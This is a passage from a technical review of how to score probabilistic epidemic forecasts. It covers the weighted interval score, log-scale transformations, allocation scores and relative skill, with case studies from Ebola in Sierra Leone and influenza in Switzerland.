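| 4 | A | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 4 | B | 0.72 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 9 | A | 0.34 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.34 | 3.91 |
| 9 | B | 0.72 | 0 | 2.40 | 3.12 | 3.70 |

Averaged over a season, the split shows why one model beats another. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead forecasts from two models, KCDE and SARIMA, in the 2016/17 influenza contest. Their intervals were about equally wide on average, but SARIMA's missed more often and by more. SARIMA's mean WIS was 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for KCDE.

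### Why the WIS is proper and how it relates to the RPS

The WIS can also be written as an average over the individual quantiles. If q is the forecast quantile at level τ, its penalty is

2τ(y − q) if y is above q, and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

For the 95% quantile, the penalty for each case by which the observed count exceeds q is therefore 19 times the penalty for each case by which it falls below q. Raising q by one changes the expected penalty by 2[P(q) − τ], so the expected penalty is lowest at the first q where P(q) reaches τ, just as the median minimizes expected absolute error. Forecasters therefore get the best expected WIS by submitting the quantiles they believe. The WIS is not strictly proper for the whole distribution, since two distributions with the same submitted quantiles always get the same score.

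Averaging this penalty over every level between 0 and 1 gives the RPS. The WIS approximates the RPS using only a selection of levels. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for 23 levels: 5% to 95% in steps of 5%, plus 1%, 2.5%, 97.5% and 99%. With these levels, the scores for nine cases are 3.41 for A and 3.24 for B, still well below the RPS values of 3.91 and 3.70. The four extra levels in the tails count as much as the others but have small penalties here, which lowers the average. With only the 19 evenly spaced levels, the scores are 3.99 and 3.87.

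Such differences matter less for ranking models. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 models from the 2016/17 influenza contest, their average WIS and RPS agreed almost perfectly. The WIS, which is proper, also agreed well with the neighbouring-bin score, which suggests that the WIS rewards near misses much as the contest organisers had wanted.

The logarithmic score gave a noticeably different ranking. It severely penalized two models called FluOutlook, which had fairly accurate central forecasts but gave far too little probability to the tails. The WIS did not penalize them severely. Bracher and colleagues also compare two negative binomial forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190 cases. The first has mean 60 and r = 4, and the second has mean 80 and r = 10. The first has the better logarithmic score because it gave 190 cases a slightly higher probability. The second has the better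 WIS; *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the values as 88.9 for the second and 105.3 for the first. A hospital planning for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first, so the second was more useful, though both were far too low.

The logarithmic score is hard to calculate from quantiles. Assessors could interpolate between the quantiles, but the forecast does not show how its probability is distributed beyond the outermost ones. With 98% intervals for 50 states, about one observation a week falls outside its interval even if every forecast is perfectly calibrated, and those observations have the largest effect on the average score.

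### What quantiles lose when counts are low

Quantile forecasts of small counts contain less information than the number of levels suggests, because several levels fall on the same whole number. For a Poisson distribution with mean 0.6, the 23 quantiles are:

| Levels | Number of levels | Quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 12 | 0 |
| 55% to 85% | 7 | 1 |
| 90% to 97.5% | 3 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 3 |

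Even so, the WIS is a clear improvement on scoring a single number. Under absolute error, the best forecast for this district was zero every week. Under the WIS, the expected score is 0.60 for submitting zero at every level and 0.34 for submitting the correct quantiles.

The quantiles give only a range for the probability of no cases, which is often the most useful number in a quiet district. Here the 50% quantile is 0 and the 55% quantile is 1, so the probability of no cases is at least 50% but below 55%. The range is much wider when a forecast gives only a median, a 50% interval and a 90% interval. B's 5% quantile is 0 and its 25% quantile is 1, so its probability of no cases is at least 5% but below 25%.

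Quantile forecasts lose the most information where cases are rarest. If the probability of no cases is 99% or more, all 23 quantiles are zero. Two forecasters who put the chance of a case at 1% and at 1 in 10,000 therefore submit identical forecasts, and both get a WIS of 0 if there are no cases and 1 if there is one. With one bin for zero and another for 1–5 cases, a single case would give them log scores of about −4.6 and −9.2. An agency that wants early warning of a disease's arrival in new places should therefore ask for the probability of at least one case as well as the quantiles.

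Quantiles also complicate PIT histograms for small counts, because the step method uses P(y−1) and P(y), which quantiles do not provide. Bracher and colleagues suggest splitting an observation that equals one of the quantiles equally between the two neighbouring bins. If it equals two quantiles, they assign half to the middle bin and a quarter to the bin on each side. This is practical, but the weights are arbitrary.

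Quantiles can also hide a poor approximation. *EpiFlow* calculates the 23 quantiles for hospital admissions from a normal distribution, as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For a forecast with B's mean and variance, this gives −4.1, −2.8, −1.7 and −0.4 at the four lowest levels. If the forecaster replaces these with zero, they match B's quantiles exactly, and an assessor could not tell that the model had given substantial probability to impossible counts.

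### What the hubs collect

Quantiles and the WIS were the standard for US forecasting hubs in the 2025–26 season. The main target in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026* was quantile forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions for the nation, the 50 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico. Teams submitted forecasts every Wednesday from November to May, for the current week and the next three. According to *rsv forecast hub*, the hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) also required quantile forecasts of weekly admissions, with the same horizons. epiENGAGE's *Flu MetroCast Hub* collected influenza forecasts for US cities and planned to score them with the WIS during the season. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) used the WIS, a version of the WIS relative to other models, and coverage.

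The main hub in Europe is RespiCast, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched in November 2023 as an expansion of its COVID-19 hub, according to ECDC's *Background*. Teams forecast the incidence of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection up to four weeks ahead during the winter. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers two winters and 26 countries and also uses the WIS. Some assessors calculate the score from the logarithms of the counts instead, as *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* proposes.

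FluSight's 2025–26 rules, several of which affect small counts, required quantiles for admissions to be whole numbers. This does not worsen an honest forecaster's expected score, because the expected penalty is linear between neighbouring whole numbers, so a whole number is always among the best choices.

Teams could also submit exactly 100 simulated paths for each place, with the weeks linked so that high counts in one week could carry over to the next. The share of paths without cases is a direct but rough estimate of the probability of no cases, which quantiles don't show. If the true probability is 11%, as in B, the share could easily be from 5% to 17%.

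Two optional targets still used bins. One was the week when admissions would peak. CDC did not score this target in places where two or more weeks tied for the highest count. It expected few ties, but they are more likely in places with few admissions. For the other target, forecasters gave the probabilities of a large increase, an increase, a stable trend, a decrease and a large decrease. CDC defined these categories by the change in admissions per 100,000 people, but any change of fewer than ten admissions counted as stable, so a small state could go from one admission to ten and still be classed as stable.

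## Comparing forecasts across small and large counts

A forecast of 11,000 cases when 10,000 occur misses by 1,000. A forecast of 30 when 10 occur misses by only 20, although it is three times the true number. The RPS and the WIS are both in units of cases, so averaging either one would give the first error fifty times the weight of the second. If the assessor adds one to every number and takes natural logarithms before comparing them, the errors are 0.095 and 1.04, so the second error is larger.

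### Why large counts dominate an average

Even ideal forecasts score worse when counts are high. If the predictive distribution is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, an ideal forecast has an expected RPS of about σ/√π. For a negative binomial distribution with r = 10, this gives 2.5 at a mean of 10 and 179 at a mean of 1,000. One place with a mean of 1,000 therefore adds as much to the total score as 71 places with a mean of 10, even if the forecasts are equally skilful.

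*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022–23 the FluSight ensemble, which takes the median of the teams' forecasts, had a mean WIS of 2,590 for national hospital admissions and 62 for states and territories. If scores were averaged over the nation and 52 states and territories, the national score would make up about 45% of the total. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* leaves national forecasts out of its main averages for this reason, but California still counts for far more than Wyoming in those averages.

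Epidemic peaks have the same effect over time. In 2022–23, the ensemble's one-week-ahead WIS was worst for the week ending 26 November, shortly before admissions peaked, and best in May, when there was little influenza.

Bracher and colleagues consider this a strength, because it directs attention to the places and weeks that matter most for public health. But a model can then miss the start of an outbreak with almost no effect on its score. It also favours forecasts that are too low. Suppose there are 100 cases this week and the true growth rate is 0.3 a week, which gives 332 cases in four weeks. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.2 predicts 223 and misses by 109. One who assumes 0.4 is equally wrong about the growth rate but predicts 495 and misses by 163.

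### Transform first, then score

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues propose a remedy in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. The assessor applies the same increasing function, such as log(count + 1), to the observed count and to the forecast, and then calculates the score as usual. If the forecast consists of quantiles or simulated counts, the assessor transforms each of them. For a full count distribution, the RPS becomes

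Σ [P(k) − 1{y ≤ k}]² × log[(k + 2)/(k + 1)]

Like the ordinary RPS, this score adds up the Brier scores for whether there will be k cases or fewer, for each k, but weights each one by the distance between k and k + 1 on the log scale. The weight is 0.69 for k = 0, 0.095 for k = 9 and 0.001 for k = 999.

The score stays proper because the weights do not depend on the forecast or the outcome, so forecasters still minimize the expected value of every term by reporting the distribution they believe.

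Dividing the ordinary score by the observed count looks similar to scoring on the log scale but is improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 10 and 40 cases are equally likely. After the division, reporting this belief gives an expected score of 0.47, while claiming an 80% chance of 10 cases gives a better (lower) score of 0.30. The division reduces the penalty for errors when the count is high, so forecasters gain by shifting probability towards low counts, as they do under absolute percentage error. On the log scale, the honest report scores better, with 0.33 against 0.45.

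Taking the logarithm of the score, instead of transforming the forecast and the observation before scoring, makes the score improper. Bosse and colleagues give an example where this rewards forecasts that are too narrow. If the outcome is log-normal with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the forecaster does best by reporting a standard deviation of 0.9.

An assessor may divide both the forecast and the observation by a number known in advance. Dividing by the population gives cases per head, and dividing by the last count before the forecast gives growth since then. Growth from one forecast week to the next is harder to assess, because the 90% quantile of growth is generally not the ratio of the two weeks' 90% quantiles. The assessor would need simulated paths or quantiles of the growth itself.

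Log-transforming the counts does not affect comparisons by the logarithmic score, because the forecast gives nine cases the same probability whether the assessor records the outcome as 9 or as log(9 + 1).

### What the log and square-root scales measure

For a single-number forecast, the error on the log scale is the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to outcome, which is close to the relative error when the two are similar. Ignoring the one added to each count before taking logs, forecasting 20 cases when 10 occur gives an error of log 2 = 0.69, and forecasting 10 when 20 occur gives an error of the same size. In the first case, the absolute percentage error is 100%, or 50% if we divide by the forecast instead of the outcome. The symmetric percentage error, which divides by the average of the two, is closest to the log error at 67%.

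The log scale also measures errors in the growth rate. In the example with 100 cases, both forecasters got the weekly growth rate wrong by 0.1 for four weeks, so both have a log error of 0.4.

Finally, a transformation can make the unavoidable part of the score, which is the expected score of an ideal forecast, roughly the same for small and large counts. The logarithm does this if the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, as it nearly is for large negative binomial counts. The square root does it if the variance is proportional to the mean, as it is for Poisson counts. The table gives approximate expected scores for ideal forecasts, again using a normal approximation and leaving out the added 1.

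| Distribution | Mean | No transformation | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 10 | 1.8 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Poisson | 100 | 5.6 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Poisson | 1,000 | 17.8 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Negative binomial, r = 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Negative binomial, r = 10 | 100 | 18.7 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Negative binomial, r = 10 | 1,000 | 179 | 2.8 | 0.18 |

With the wrong transformation, the score still depends on the size of the count. For example, taking the logarithm of Poisson counts gives small counts ten times the weight of large ones.

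### European COVID-19 forecasts on the log scale

Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European countries, which seven models had submitted between March 2021 and December 2022. To find out which transformation suited the data, they fitted the relationship

WIS = constant × (forecast median)^β

A β of 1 would favour the logarithm, and a β of 0.5 would favour the square root. The estimates ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across the two targets and four horizons, so the logarithm was the better choice but slightly too strong. For cases two weeks ahead, β was 0.877, so the typical WIS is about 3,200 times as high for a forecast of 100,000 cases as for a forecast of 10. After a square-root transformation, the ratio was still more than ten. On the log scale, it was about two, but forecasts of small counts now had the higher WIS.

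For individual forecasts, the models ranked mostly the same on the original and log scales. The rankings differed noticeably once scores were averaged over many countries and weeks, and more so at longer horizons. The hub's ensemble came first on both scales. Among the case forecasts, a model called ILM-EKF did better on the log scale because its overshoots were penalized less in relative terms. The baseline, a simple reference forecast, did worse because its intervals often reached down to zero, which makes them very wide on the log scale.

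The natural and log scales penalise different mistakes most heavily, as forecasts for Germany show. The natural scale heavily penalised predictions of further growth when cases had already peaked in May 2022. It only slightly penalised missing the upswing from low numbers in July 2021, which the log scale penalised heavily.

The analysis left out about 13% of the observations as data anomalies, and up to 0.2% of each model's forecasts because they were so far from the outcome that they distorted the averages. Bosse and colleagues say that a normal evaluation should keep such forecasts, so the changes in ranking might be different there.

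### Zeros, the added constant and hospital beds

The log scale has its own problem because it turns small differences between low counts into large errors. Forecasting no cases when two occur gives an error of log 3 = 1.10, the same as forecasting 10,000 when 30,000 occur. On this scale, an interval from 0 to 100 is as wide as one from 100 to 10,200. In a district with few cases, much of the score therefore reflects chance. An ideal Poisson forecast with mean 1 has an expected score of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for one with mean 1,000.

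The added constant is also arbitrary, and it matters a great deal near zero:

| Forecast and outcome | Add 0.001 | Add 1 | Add 10 | Add 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 7.60 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 30 and 10 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.69 | 0.020 |
| 11,000 and 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.087 |

If the constant added to the counts is tiny, the smallest places dominate the average score. In the European data, adding 0.001 gave the smallest countries the largest weight. A very large constant makes the transformation almost linear, so the ranking returns to that of the natural scale. As a rule of thumb, the constant makes little difference to counts more than five times its size. Bosse and colleagues used 1 but suggest that 10 may be better when forecasts put a lot of probability near zero. They also recommend plotting each place's average score under several constants to see which places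 affect the result most. An agency should announce its constant in advance, as it should its main score.

The most practical objection to log-scale scores is that hospitals have to plan for the absolute number of patients. If a forecast for a large region is 1,000 admissions too low, 1,000 people may be left without a bed, even if the relative error is only 10%. Bosse and colleagues accept this and propose log-scale scores as a complement to ordinary ones. An agency that wants a single number can take a weighted sum of the two, with weights that make its priorities explicit.

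### Rating forecasts against the best achievable score

An assessor can keep the score unchanged and compare it with what an ideal forecast would achieve for a count of that size. Tichy and colleagues developed such a rating for shop sales. They constructed artificial forecasts that were as good as Poisson noise allows in every department. The mean RPS was 0.63 in a food department selling 2.5 of each item a day and 0.18 in a hobby department selling 0.3, which wrongly made the food forecasts look worse. Dividing by mean sales gave 0.26 and 0.57, which was wrong in the opposite direction.

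Their method has four steps:

1. Group the forecasts by predicted mean, with boundaries evenly spaced on a log scale.
2. Calculate the average score in each group.
3. Compare it with the expected score of an ideal Poisson forecast, and with reference values for grades from "excellent" to "unacceptable".
4. Average the grades over the groups.

Bias is assessed separately. Weeks have to be grouped by the forecast count rather than the observed count, because the weeks with the highest observed counts include many that were high by chance, and even ideal forecasts look too low in those weeks.

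The user sets the grades at one mean, and a formula extends them to others:

variance = μ + fμ^1.5

For example, Tichy and colleagues call a variance of 26 "good" at a mean of 10. This makes f about 0.5, which allows a variance of about 600 at a mean of 100. The exponent is a compromise between 1, for independent sources of noise, and 2, for perfectly correlated ones.

They then rated a machine-learning model called LightGBM. Its absolute error was 57% of sales in the food department and 66% in a household department. The household forecasts still got the better grade, 76% against 65%, because they were closer to the best accuracy possible at that department's lower sales.

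The same idea can be applied to disease counts, but with different reference values. Shoppers mostly buy independently, so Poisson noise is a sensible lower limit for sales. Infections cluster, which adds variance, and nobody knows how much of it a perfect forecaster could remove. An assessor would have to choose a negative binomial reference (an exponent of 2, with f = 1/r), and setting r too low would make every model look good. The groups also need many forecasts, and 50 states and 30 weeks give only 1,500 per horizon, compared with 853,720 in the sales data.

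### Scoring the harm from misallocated resources

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) starts with an agency that must divide K units of a scarce resource, such as ventilators, among several places. The agency uses the forecasts to minimise the expected unmet need. Moving one unit from place A to place B helps if B is more likely than A to need it, so the best division makes the probability of a shortage the same everywhere. Each place therefore gets the same quantile of its own forecast, with the quantile level chosen so that the allocations add up to K.

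Units such as beds cannot be divided, so the agency can hand them out one at a time, always to the place most likely to need another. Suppose two hospitals each expect four admissions, one under a Poisson forecast and the other under a negative binomial forecast with r = 2. If there are 16 beds, the first hospital gets seven and the second gets nine.

The allocation score is the unmet need that results, minus the part that nobody could have avoided:

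score = Σ max(0, need − allocation) − max(0, total need − K)

In an example from the paper, the forecasts for two places are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4, and there are 10 units of a resource to divide between them. The best division under these forecasts is 2 and 8. If the places turn out to need 1 and 10, two units of need go unmet. One of these was unavoidable because total need was 11, so the score is 1. Forecasts with means of 2 and 8 would have led to the same division and the same score. The allocation score therefore rewards forecasters for getting the relative needs of different places right, and doesn't penalize an error that inflates every place's forecast by the same factor.

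Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states during the Omicron wave of 2021–22, two weeks ahead and with 15,000 units to divide. These are four of the ten models that forecast admissions for 3 January 2022, near the peak:

| Model | Mean WIS | Rank | Allocation score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 91 | 1 | 995 | 3 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 102 | 2 | 1,358 | 8 |
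| CU-select | 133 | 4 | 669 | 1 |
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 159 | 5 | 873 | 2 |

CU-select's forecasts were too low in most states, which its WIS reflects, but they gave a good indication of where the need would be greatest. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to the observed numbers in many states, but allocating resources based on them would have given too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California.

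Averaged over 13 weeks, the two scores agreed more closely, with the same four models at the top. The ensemble had the best allocation score, 389. Dividing the units by population, without any forecast, scored 464. No individual model beat that, a result the WIS could not have revealed.

The allocation decision was hypothetical, however, and the results depend on K. Differences between models are largest when supply is close to total need, and nearly vanish when supply is ample or far too small. The score also doesn't help an agency decide how many units to buy. The right tool for that decision is the penalty for a single quantile, which is one of the penalties that make up the WIS. If a unit costs C and each unit of unmet need costs L, the agency should buy the quantile at level 1 − C/L, which is the 95% quantile if each unit of unmet need costs 20 times as much as a unit of supply.

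Hubs collect only quantiles, so Gerding and colleagues had to guess the rest of each distribution. They note that this guesswork makes the score improper when applied retrospectively, and suggest that hubs could ask teams to submit the allocations themselves.

### Relative skill when forecasts are missing

Averages also mislead when teams skip weeks or places. As *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* points out, a model that submits mostly in quiet periods gets a low average WIS whatever its skill. Many hubs therefore report relative skill, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* describes as a tournament between pairs of models:

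1. For each pair, take only the forecasts that both models made, and divide one mean score by the other.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios, including the ratio of 1 with itself.
3. Divide by the result for a baseline model.

Suppose model A and the baseline have forecasts for equal numbers of quiet and peak weeks, while model B has forecasts only for quiet weeks.

| | Quiet weeks | Peak weeks | Average | Relative skill |
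|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 80 | 44 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 9 | – | 9 | 0.90 |
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1.00 |

B has by far the lowest average score, but A beat it in the weeks they both forecast. A's ratios are 8/9 against B, 44/55 against the baseline and 1 against itself, with a geometric mean of 0.893. Dividing this by the baseline's geometric mean of 1.116 gives A a relative WIS of 0.80. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* reports a relative WIS of 0.61 for the US hub's ensemble, or 39% less error than the baseline. Frutos and colleagues use "relative WIS" for a plain ratio of two models' mean scores, which gives the same answer if every model made every forecast.

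The method can't show how B would have done at the peak. It also works poorly if models have few forecasts in common, so the scoringutils paper advises comparing only models that submitted at least half of the forecasts.

Relative skill does not remove the effect of large counts either, because it is a ratio of two averages that large counts dominate. The FluSight evaluation calculated relative WIS for 2022–23 on both the natural and log scales. The top five models were the same on both, and the paper reports no notable differences. But some lower-ranked models changed considerably. JHU_IDD-CovidSP had the worst score of all 18 models on the natural scale, 1.88, but was among the best seven on the log scale, with 0.82. CEPH-Rtrend_fluH went from 0.84 on the natural scale, better than the baseline, to 1.07 on the log scale, worse than the baseline. Someone choosing between these two models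 would need to know which scale was used.

### Testing whether a difference is more than chance

A lower average score may be luck. The scoringutils package offers two standard tests, but both assume independent forecasts and so find too many significant differences when errors persist from week to week. The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, allows for this dependence. Let d_t be the difference between two models' scores in week t, and d̄ its average over n weeks. For forecasts h weeks ahead, the test statistic is

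DM = d̄ / √(V/n), where V = γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + … + γ_{h−1})

Here γ_0 is the variance of the differences and γ_j is the covariance between differences j weeks apart. If the models are equally good and the series is long, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution.

Suppose two models' four-week-ahead forecasts differ by 0.7 on average over 52 weeks, with a standard deviation of 2. If the weeks were independent, the statistic would be 0.7/(2/√52) = 2.5, with a p-value of 0.01. With the correlations from the earlier example of four-week-ahead errors (0.75, 0.5 and 0.25), V is four times as large, so the statistic falls to 1.26 and the p-value rises to 0.21.

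To allow for dependence between places, the assessor should average the score differences between models over places before testing the resulting weekly series. On the natural scale, a single peak may account for most of the difference, so even a long series can contain little information about which model is better.

In *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*, Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) used the test on monthly dengue forecasts for 2,457 Mexican municipalities. Adding local data derived from web searches, maps, weather and air quality to an existing forecasting model lowered the mean WIS by 0.0051 one month ahead (95% interval 0.0027 to 0.0081, from resampling blocks of months; p < 0.001). At three and six months, the mean WIS rose slightly, but not significantly.

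Forecasts at one month improved on average, but they got better in only 47.6% of municipalities. The gains added up to 17.6 and the losses to 5.1, so large gains in a minority of places outweighed small losses elsewhere. A health ministry responsible for the whole country might well accept that result, but a typical municipality would have been slightly better off with the old model.

Muslim and colleagues also grouped the results by how many cases each municipality later reported. The extra data improved three-month-ahead forecasts for months with medium or high counts and worsened them for months with no cases. Any model that simply predicts more cases would produce this pattern, because the groups depend on the outcome. Grouping by the previous month's count or by the forecast would avoid the problem.

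## What assessments of single outbreaks and seasons have found

### Ebola in Western Area, Sierra Leone

The Ebola epidemic in Western Area lasted 27 weeks and ended in February 2015. Funk and colleagues had published weekly forecasts of it since late November, and in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* they examined how good their model had been. They made forecasts from the third week of the epidemic onwards, each based on the cases reported up to then. This gave 24 forecasts one week ahead, 23 two weeks ahead and 22 three weeks ahead.

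All 16 forecast variants used the same transmission model, fitted to the data, but differed in three aspects of how it was run forward. Random variation in transmission and reporting was either kept or removed. The forecast started either from the latest week or from the week before, for which the data gave a firmer estimate. The transmission rate either kept drifting or was held at one of three values: its last value, its average over the last two weeks, or its average over the last three.

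Three simpler models served as comparisons. One had the same stages of infection but a single transmission rate for the whole epidemic. Another, the no-change model, assumed that weekly cases would stay at their current level. The third was an autoregression, which predicts each value from the one before and does not model how the disease spreads.

Funk and colleagues tested calibration by checking whether the randomised PIT was uniform. They took a p-value of 0.1 or more as no evidence of miscalibration, and 0.01 or less as good evidence of it. They also calculated the RPS, the DSS, the absolute error of the median, sharpness (a robust version of the standard deviation) and bias. For an observed count y, the bias is

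B = 1 − [P(y) + P(y−1)]

B is the forecast probability of more than y cases, 1 − P(y), minus the probability of fewer, P(y−1). It runs from −1, when the whole forecast lies below the observed count, to 1, when it all lies above. If nine cases occur, the negative binomial forecast with mean 4 and r = 2 has B = −0.82, because it gave a probability of 7.5% to higher counts and 89.6% to lower ones. If three occur, B = 0.05.

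An ideal forecast has an average bias of zero even when counts are small. The simpler formula 1 − 2P(y) averages −0.31 for an ideal Poisson forecast with mean 1, because the ordinary PIT of a count is too high on average. A bias of 0.3 means that the probability above the observed count was, on average, 30 percentage points more than the probability below it, not that forecasts were 30% too high.

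The best-calibrated variant overall had no random variation, started from the latest week and held the transmission rate at its last value. The table gives p-values for this variant and for others that each differ from it in one respect.

| Variant | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best variant | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 | <0.01 |
| Transmission rate keeps drifting | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
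| Rate averaged over three weeks | 0.21 | <0.01 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Starts one week earlier | 0.09 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Random variation kept (published version) | 0.02 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The version published during the epidemic was therefore miscalibrated at every horizon. Averaging the transmission rate over past weeks probably made the forecasts worse because transmission was falling, which left the average out of date. The estimated reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August to 0.3 in February. None of the variants projected this decline forward, and Funk and colleagues give that as one reason why their forecasts were too high. The bias of the best variant grew from 0.13 one week ahead to 0.44 five weeks ahead.

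Picking the best of 16 variants on the same few forecasts overstates how well that variant performs. But the ranking of the variants hardly changed from very early in the epidemic, so the team could have switched to a better one in time if they had been checking the ranking.

### Should a forecast have to pass a calibration test?

One week ahead, the best variant and the autoregression were level, with an RPS of 31 each. Two weeks ahead, the results were:

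| Model | Calibration (p) | Sharpness | Bias | RPS | DSS | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission model, best variant | 0.14 | 150 | 0.20 | 50 | 12 | 65 |
| Autoregression | 0.03 | 77 | −0.18 | 43 | 9.9 | 60 |
| No change | <0.01 | 42 | −0.04 | 48 | 16 | 61 |
| Single transmission rate | <0.01 | 400 | 0.35 | 120 | 12 | 160 |

The plain autoregression beat the transmission model on both proper scores. At three weeks, its ranked probability score was 53, compared with 60 for the no-change model and 81 for the transmission model. Low bias is weak evidence of a good forecast. The no-change model had low bias because its overpredictions and underpredictions cancelled out, but its forecasts were much too narrow.

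Funk and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating calibration as a prerequisite, arguing that a miscalibrated forecast gives officials the wrong probabilities to plan with. An agency would first discard the miscalibrated models, then use the RPS or the DSS to choose among the rest. Under this rule, it would choose the transmission model at two weeks, because the autoregression fails the calibration test.

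That is a good reason to care about calibration, but a p-value is a poor way to enforce it with so few forecasts. If every one-week-ahead forecast had been 0.4 standard deviations too high, a test of the average bias would have detected it only about half the time. At longer horizons the errors overlap from week to week, which makes the test reject too many good forecasts. A p-value of 0.14 for one model and 0.03 for another is weak evidence that the first is better calibrated. At three weeks all four models show some evidence of miscalibration, so a strict rule would leave the agency with no forecast at that horizon.

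A proper score seems better than a calibration check for choosing between models, since it already penalises miscalibration, but the check is more useful for finding what to repair. In *Projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact*, a study of the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak in the DRC, the modellers scored their projections one, two, four and eight weeks ahead by the logarithm of the probability given to the reported count. They calibrated two of their models during the outbreak and used the calibrated versions for their projections of 25 February 2019.

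In Western Area, the autoregression tended to predict too few cases and the transmission model too many. Predicting too many may be less harmful when deciding how many beds to provide, but the RPS penalises both errors in the same way.

### Influenza-like illness in Switzerland

The Swiss comparison by Held and Meyer covers a much longer series with much larger counts. The data are weekly estimates from the Sentinella reporting system of the number of people with influenza-like illness from 2000 to 2016. They used the last 213 weeks to assess forecasts one week ahead. They also forecast the next 30 weeks at the start of December in four successive years.

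Besides hhh4, GLARMA and ARIMA, they tried prophet and KCDE. Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, fits a trend and a seasonal pattern. KCDE builds its forecast from past weeks that resemble the present. The historical forecast was a log-normal distribution fitted to the counts for the same calendar week in earlier years. In the table, RMSE is the root mean squared error.

| Method | 1 week: RMSE | DSS | Log score | Season: RMSE | DSS | Log score |
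|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hhh4 | 1,769 | 13.58 | 7.71 | 8,749 | 16.13 | 9.25 |
| GLARMA | 2,450 | 13.59 | 7.71 | 5,558 | 19.61 | 9.12 |
| ARIMA | 2,287 | 13.78 | 7.73 | 8,471 | 16.43 | 8.88 |
| KCDE | 1,963 | 13.79 | 7.80 | – | – | – |
| prophet | 5,614 | 15.00 | 8.03 | 7,627 | 16.44 | 8.91 |
| Historical | 5,010 | 14.90 | 8.06 | 6,527 | 15.99 | 8.86 |

Last week's count is the most useful predictor for a one-week-ahead forecast, and hhh4 uses it directly. According to HIDDA.forecasting's *Forecasting Swiss ILI counts using surveillance::hhh4*, each case leads on average to between 0.47 and 1.25 cases the following week, depending on the season. Calculated from the published coefficients, this factor is above one from about mid-October to early February and drops by 44% in Christmas week. The endemic part adds only about 110 to 380 cases a week, so during an epidemic the forecast is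 close to last week's count times the seasonal factor.

GLARMA's typical error was much larger than hhh4's, but the two models tied on the logarithmic score. Their size parameters r are almost the same, about 5, so each model's predictive standard deviation is roughly 44% of the mean. At a mean of 10,000 cases, that is 4,400 cases, so an extra error of several hundred cases adds a lot to the squared error but barely changes the predicted probability of the observed count.

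The lead of hhh4 over ARIMA is not large either. In Meyer's output, ARIMA's worst weekly DSS was 62.8, compared with 28.7 for hhh4. If ARIMA's worst had also been 28.7, its mean DSS would have been 13.62 instead of 13.78. A calibration test of the hhh4 forecasts gave a p-value of 0.5.

The historical forecast had the best DSS and logarithmic score for the season ahead. The count in early December is of little use for predicting February, and hhh4 can forecast that far only by feeding its own predictions back into the model. If the weekly factor is 5% too high for ten weeks, the predicted count ends up 63% too high. The historical forecast avoids this build-up of error, and it already includes the differences in size and timing between past winters. The median hhh4 forecast put the peak in calendar week 5 every year, but the actual peaks came in weeks 6, 8, 6 and 6.

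The historical forecast ignores recent counts, so its prediction for any given week is the same one week ahead as 30 weeks ahead. Its DSS still rises from 14.90 to 15.99 in the table because the four season-long periods leave out much of the summer and autumn, when counts are low and easier to predict in absolute terms. Part of the rise for the other methods must have the same cause, so the table exaggerates how much their forecasts worsen further ahead.

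Four seasons are also very few. The scores by season come from the hhh4 and ARIMA pages and from HIDDA.forecasting's *Forecasting Swiss ILI counts using simple log-normals by calendar week*:

| Season | DSS: historical | DSS: hhh4 | Log score: historical | Log score: ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 15.70 | 16.49 | 8.73 | 8.98 |
| 2013–14 | 15.81 | 15.09 | 8.50 | 8.32 |
| 2014–15 | 16.12 | 16.54 | 9.11 | 9.07 |
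| 2015–16 | 16.33 | 16.40 | 9.10 | 9.16 |

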